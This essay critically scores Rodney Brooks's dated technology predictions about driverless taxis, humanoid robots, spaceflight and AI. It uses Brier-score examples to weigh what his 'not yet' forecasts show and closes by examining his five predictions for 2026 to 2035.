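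Brooks also has a rule that a robot takes at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to succeed 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each further 9. A robot that helps someone in or out of a bed or chair ten times a day would fail about once every 100 days at 99.9%, which is far too often if a failure means dropping them. At 99.999% it would fail about once in 27 years, but by Brooks's rule reaching that level takes at least 30 years. He offers no data for the rule, and it fits his own career in robotics better than software, where coding agents improved much faster.

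Brooks expects the word "humanoid" to change its meaning before the robots become useful. He predicts that companies will replace the legs with wheels, then add a third arm or swap the hands for suction cups, and still call the result a humanoid. He has used the word loosely himself. He says his company Rethink Robotics is the only one to have deployed humanoids at scale, but its robots had no legs, and one of them, Sawyer, had only one arm. A bet on humanoids should therefore specify the task rather than the robot's shape.

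### Driverless taxis and "hemming and hawing"

The meaning of "self-driving" has already changed in this way. In 2018, Brooks says, it meant a car that went wherever its owner told it to, with no other human input. It now usually means a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and staff who can help from a distance. The leading American service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. By Brooks's account, Waymo has agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and freelance workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

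Waymo's service relies partly on staff who answer requests from its cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in its area before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He created a new category for the prediction, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking it wrong. The category covers achievements that look like what he said would take longer but are not what companies had promised.

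The category describes a real difference, because remote staff cost money and the main commercial attraction of a driverless taxi is not having to pay a driver. How much they cost depends on how often they step in, and Brooks had only reports that it was every mile or two. One participant in a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), had heard that it was over 100 miles. The same reader called Brooks self-congratulatory and complained that his standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would meet it. Brooks's better argument is that his prediction was for "arbitrary" locations, while Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him right at his house.

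The new category becomes a problem when it affects only some of the predictions. In July 2026 Brooks also relaxed his definition for his prediction that driverless taxis would not be running in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He agreed to count services with remote staff, since the world had "changed out from under" him. This was unlikely to make the prediction fail, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he had applied the same definition to his 2032 prediction, he would have had to rely entirely on the argument about drop-off points. A scorer should use one definition for both predictions.

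Brooks's predictions did far better than the car industry's. He kept a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 had passed by the end of 2025, and none of the 20 had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat them all if that happened, but Tesla had none on the road at the end of 2020.

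### Counting the results

The lists contain 53 separate dates. Brooks has now settled 34 of them, with these results by his own verdicts:

| Label | Settled | Right | Wrong | Hemming and hawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET | 24 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| BY | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A year with no label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NIML | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only "no earlier than" (NET) prediction Brooks marks as wrong is about investors. In 2021 he wrote that they had seen through the hype about deep learning sooner than he expected, and that he had made the prediction out of frustration. The "not in my lifetime" (NIML) prediction he marks as correct is about the Hyperloop, a plan for very fast trains in tubes. He settled it 26 years early because the last company working on it had closed.

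The BY predictions are a better test because they require something to happen. Six of the eight succeeded, but three of those six are about people discussing the limits of deep learning. One of the three had a deadline of 2017, which had passed when Brooks published the list, and he noted then that the discussion was already happening. A fourth predicted the emergence of a "next big thing" in AI.

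That leaves four BY predictions about engineering, all of them in spaceflight. Two came true when a private company flew people on a suborbital flight in 2018 and an American rocket carried people into orbit in 2020. Brooks also expected a second American company to launch people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did not do so until June 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, which did not happen. Including the one about the conversational agent, he has scored five predictions that engineers would have something working by a certain year, and judged two right and three too optimistic. The sample is small, but it suggests that Brooks is not pessimistic when he has to name a deadline.

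In 2021 Brooks did not accept the pandemic as an excuse for other forecasters' misses, because his predictions were about how much difference unexpected events make. He held himself to the same standard in 2026. After Blue Origin announced in January that it would pause its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon, he wrote in July that he had been too optimistic and that outside events happen all the time.

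The tourist flights were one of seven predictions he settled early that month. The other six were NET predictions, which he marked as right. Some of the six were nearly certain to be right. For example, the one about electric cars could fail only if their share of American car sales rose from under 8.5% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. The three about 2028 still had 17 months left, so he could have waited. Settling a NET prediction before its date can only add a success, because a failure is obvious as soon as the event happens.

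### What a NET prediction is worth

A NET prediction comes true if nothing happens, and it does not show how confident the forecaster is. Brooks noticed the first problem himself. He had predicted that motorways would not have special lanes for driverless cars before 2021, and that car parks where cars park themselves would not appear before 2023. Both predictions came true, but in 2022 he realised that nobody was working on either idea and asked whether he deserved any credit.

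Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of ten technologies will arrive within five years. A confident forecaster gives each a 90% chance, a cautious one gives each 20%, and the third always says "not yet", which amounts to 0%. If two of the ten arrive, the cautious forecaster scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.16. The table gives all three forecasters' scores if two technologies arrive and if six do.

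| Forecaster | Two of ten arrive | Six of ten arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (90%) | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Cautious (20%) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Always "not yet" (0%) | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Someone who says "not yet" to everything does nearly as well as a cautious forecaster and much better than a confident one when technology moves slowly, but does worst of the three when it moves fast. A good score for "not yet" is therefore evidence that the field moved slowly, and only weak evidence that the forecaster understood it.

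We can do a similar calculation for Brooks by assuming that each NET label meant a 10% chance of the event happening before the date he gave. If only the prediction about investors counts as a miss, his 24 settled NET predictions score 0.043, compared with 0.042 for someone who gave all 24 a probability of zero. If the taxi service also counts as a miss, the scores are 0.077 and 0.083. These results don't distinguish Brooks from someone who thought none of the events would ever happen.

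The predictions still have value because few people were saying "not yet" in 2018. People on social media called Brooks a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. If the executives in Brooks's chart were 90% sure of the 18 predictions that have come due, they score 0.81. Brooks was right to disbelieve the hype, but that alone doesn't show that he knew which technologies would be slow and which would be fast.

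He could have shown this by giving several probabilities for each item. If he had given driverless taxis a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2032, readers would have known how surprised to be when Waymo succeeded in 2024. His pairs of NET and BY dates provide some of this information, because an event can fall outside the window on either side. But he gave only a few pairs, and the only one he has settled in AI is for the next big thing.

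### Assessments by other people

Nobody seems to have scored the whole list independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a favourable column, recommended Brooks's scorecard of that January as a way to put technology companies' promises in perspective. It said that sceptics about driverless taxis might feel vindicated now that authorities had ordered the taxis off the streets. That had happened to Cruise, which General Motors later shut down, but its rival Waymo went on to provide 4 million rides that year. The column also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. Nearly three years later, it has not come.

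Another reader on Hacker News suggested that anyone who wants a credible scorecard should put the predictions on a public forecasting site, such as Metaculus. On these sites, forecasters agree in advance on what will count, and somebody else decides the result. That would have settled the arguments about taxis and the next big thing, and it might have prevented small errors like the one in the date for the first driverless taxi service. Brooks's 2021 scorecard gives it as NET 2022 and later ones as NET 2021, although he says he has not changed the text of his predictions. Both dates were right by his definition, so the error doesn't affect his score.

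### What the lists leave out

Brooks's 2018 lists contain almost nothing about writing, programming and mathematics, the areas where AI has advanced most. He did not predict when a program would write a good essay, fix a bug or prove a new theorem. The closest item, on a conversational agent, is about memory and repetition. His record therefore can't show that he was wrong about the AI-written proofs of November 2026, but it gives no reason to trust his judgement in these areas.

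The omission is understandable, because Brooks chose subjects that people were excited about in 2018, and few people then expected much from language models. But it limits how far his success can be generalised. Nearly all the NET predictions he got right involve vehicles, rockets, robots or roads, which somebody has to build, test and pay for. A reader who concluded from them that AI in general moves slowly would be making the mistake Brooks warns about, by inferring his broad competence as a forecaster from his performance on one kind of prediction.

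In January 2023 Brooks added several undated forecasts in response to the hype of the time, which never entered the tables. He doubted that the metaverse, a much-promoted virtual world, would succeed. He also wrote that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off as people found it hard to build real products with them, but more than a billion people now use such products.

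Brooks also forecast in 2023 that existing cryptocurrencies would lose their remaining value. Bitcoin cost about $17,000 on the day of the forecast and passed $100,000 in December 2024. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks recalled that in 2018 he had nearly predicted a collapse in Bitcoin's price, and said he was wise to have left the subject alone because he knew nothing about it, but he didn't mention his 2023 forecast.

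### Five predictions for 2026 to 2035

Most of the dates left in Brooks's 2018 lists are in the 2030s and 2040s, so he has made a new set of predictions. He posted five on social media in March 2025 and repeated them on his blog in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They cover the ten years to 1 January 2036, and he will review them every January. None has a probability or a date within the decade.

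Brooks's prediction about driverless cars is the easiest to check. He says that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that "No one else matters". If Tesla or a newcomer runs one of the two largest American driverless services in 2035, he will have been wrong. He adds that the key measure will be how often people have to intervene, because that determines profit. Outsiders can test this only if the companies publish the figure.

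Brooks also makes a fairly clear prediction about neural computation, which is that there will be interesting academic work on replacements for today's artificial neurons but no clear winner by 2036. He would be wrong if most leading AI systems ran on a replacement by then. Training a new model can cost billions of dollars, so the incentive to find a replacement is enormous, but he still expects it to take a long time.

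Brooks predicts that the successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly, and that the benefits will be in chemistry and materials. A quantum computer that broke widely used encryption would count against his prediction. People would disagree about how to score a machine that did a little of both, because he does not define "successful".

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoid robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", which can't be scored until somebody chooses a test. His complaints about today's robots suggest either reaching into a bag for an object the robot can't see or sorting several small objects within one hand. He also predicts that walking humanoids will be too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invent new types of mechanical system. If families are living with walking robots in 2035, he could reply that the machinery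 was new, so he should say now what would qualify as new.

The fifth prediction, about language models, will be the hardest to score. Brooks says that models able to explain which data led to which outputs will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid, and that developers will build mechanisms around the models to box them in. In his first review, in January 2026, he counted it as progress that Google's Gemini gives links to its sources. But a link to a web page the chatbot has just looked up does not show which texts in its training data produced the answer. If he means the links, the prediction had largely come true before the decade began. If he means the training data, people already use language models for much useful work without this kind of explanation, and he would have to argue that those deployments are annoying, dangerous or stupid.
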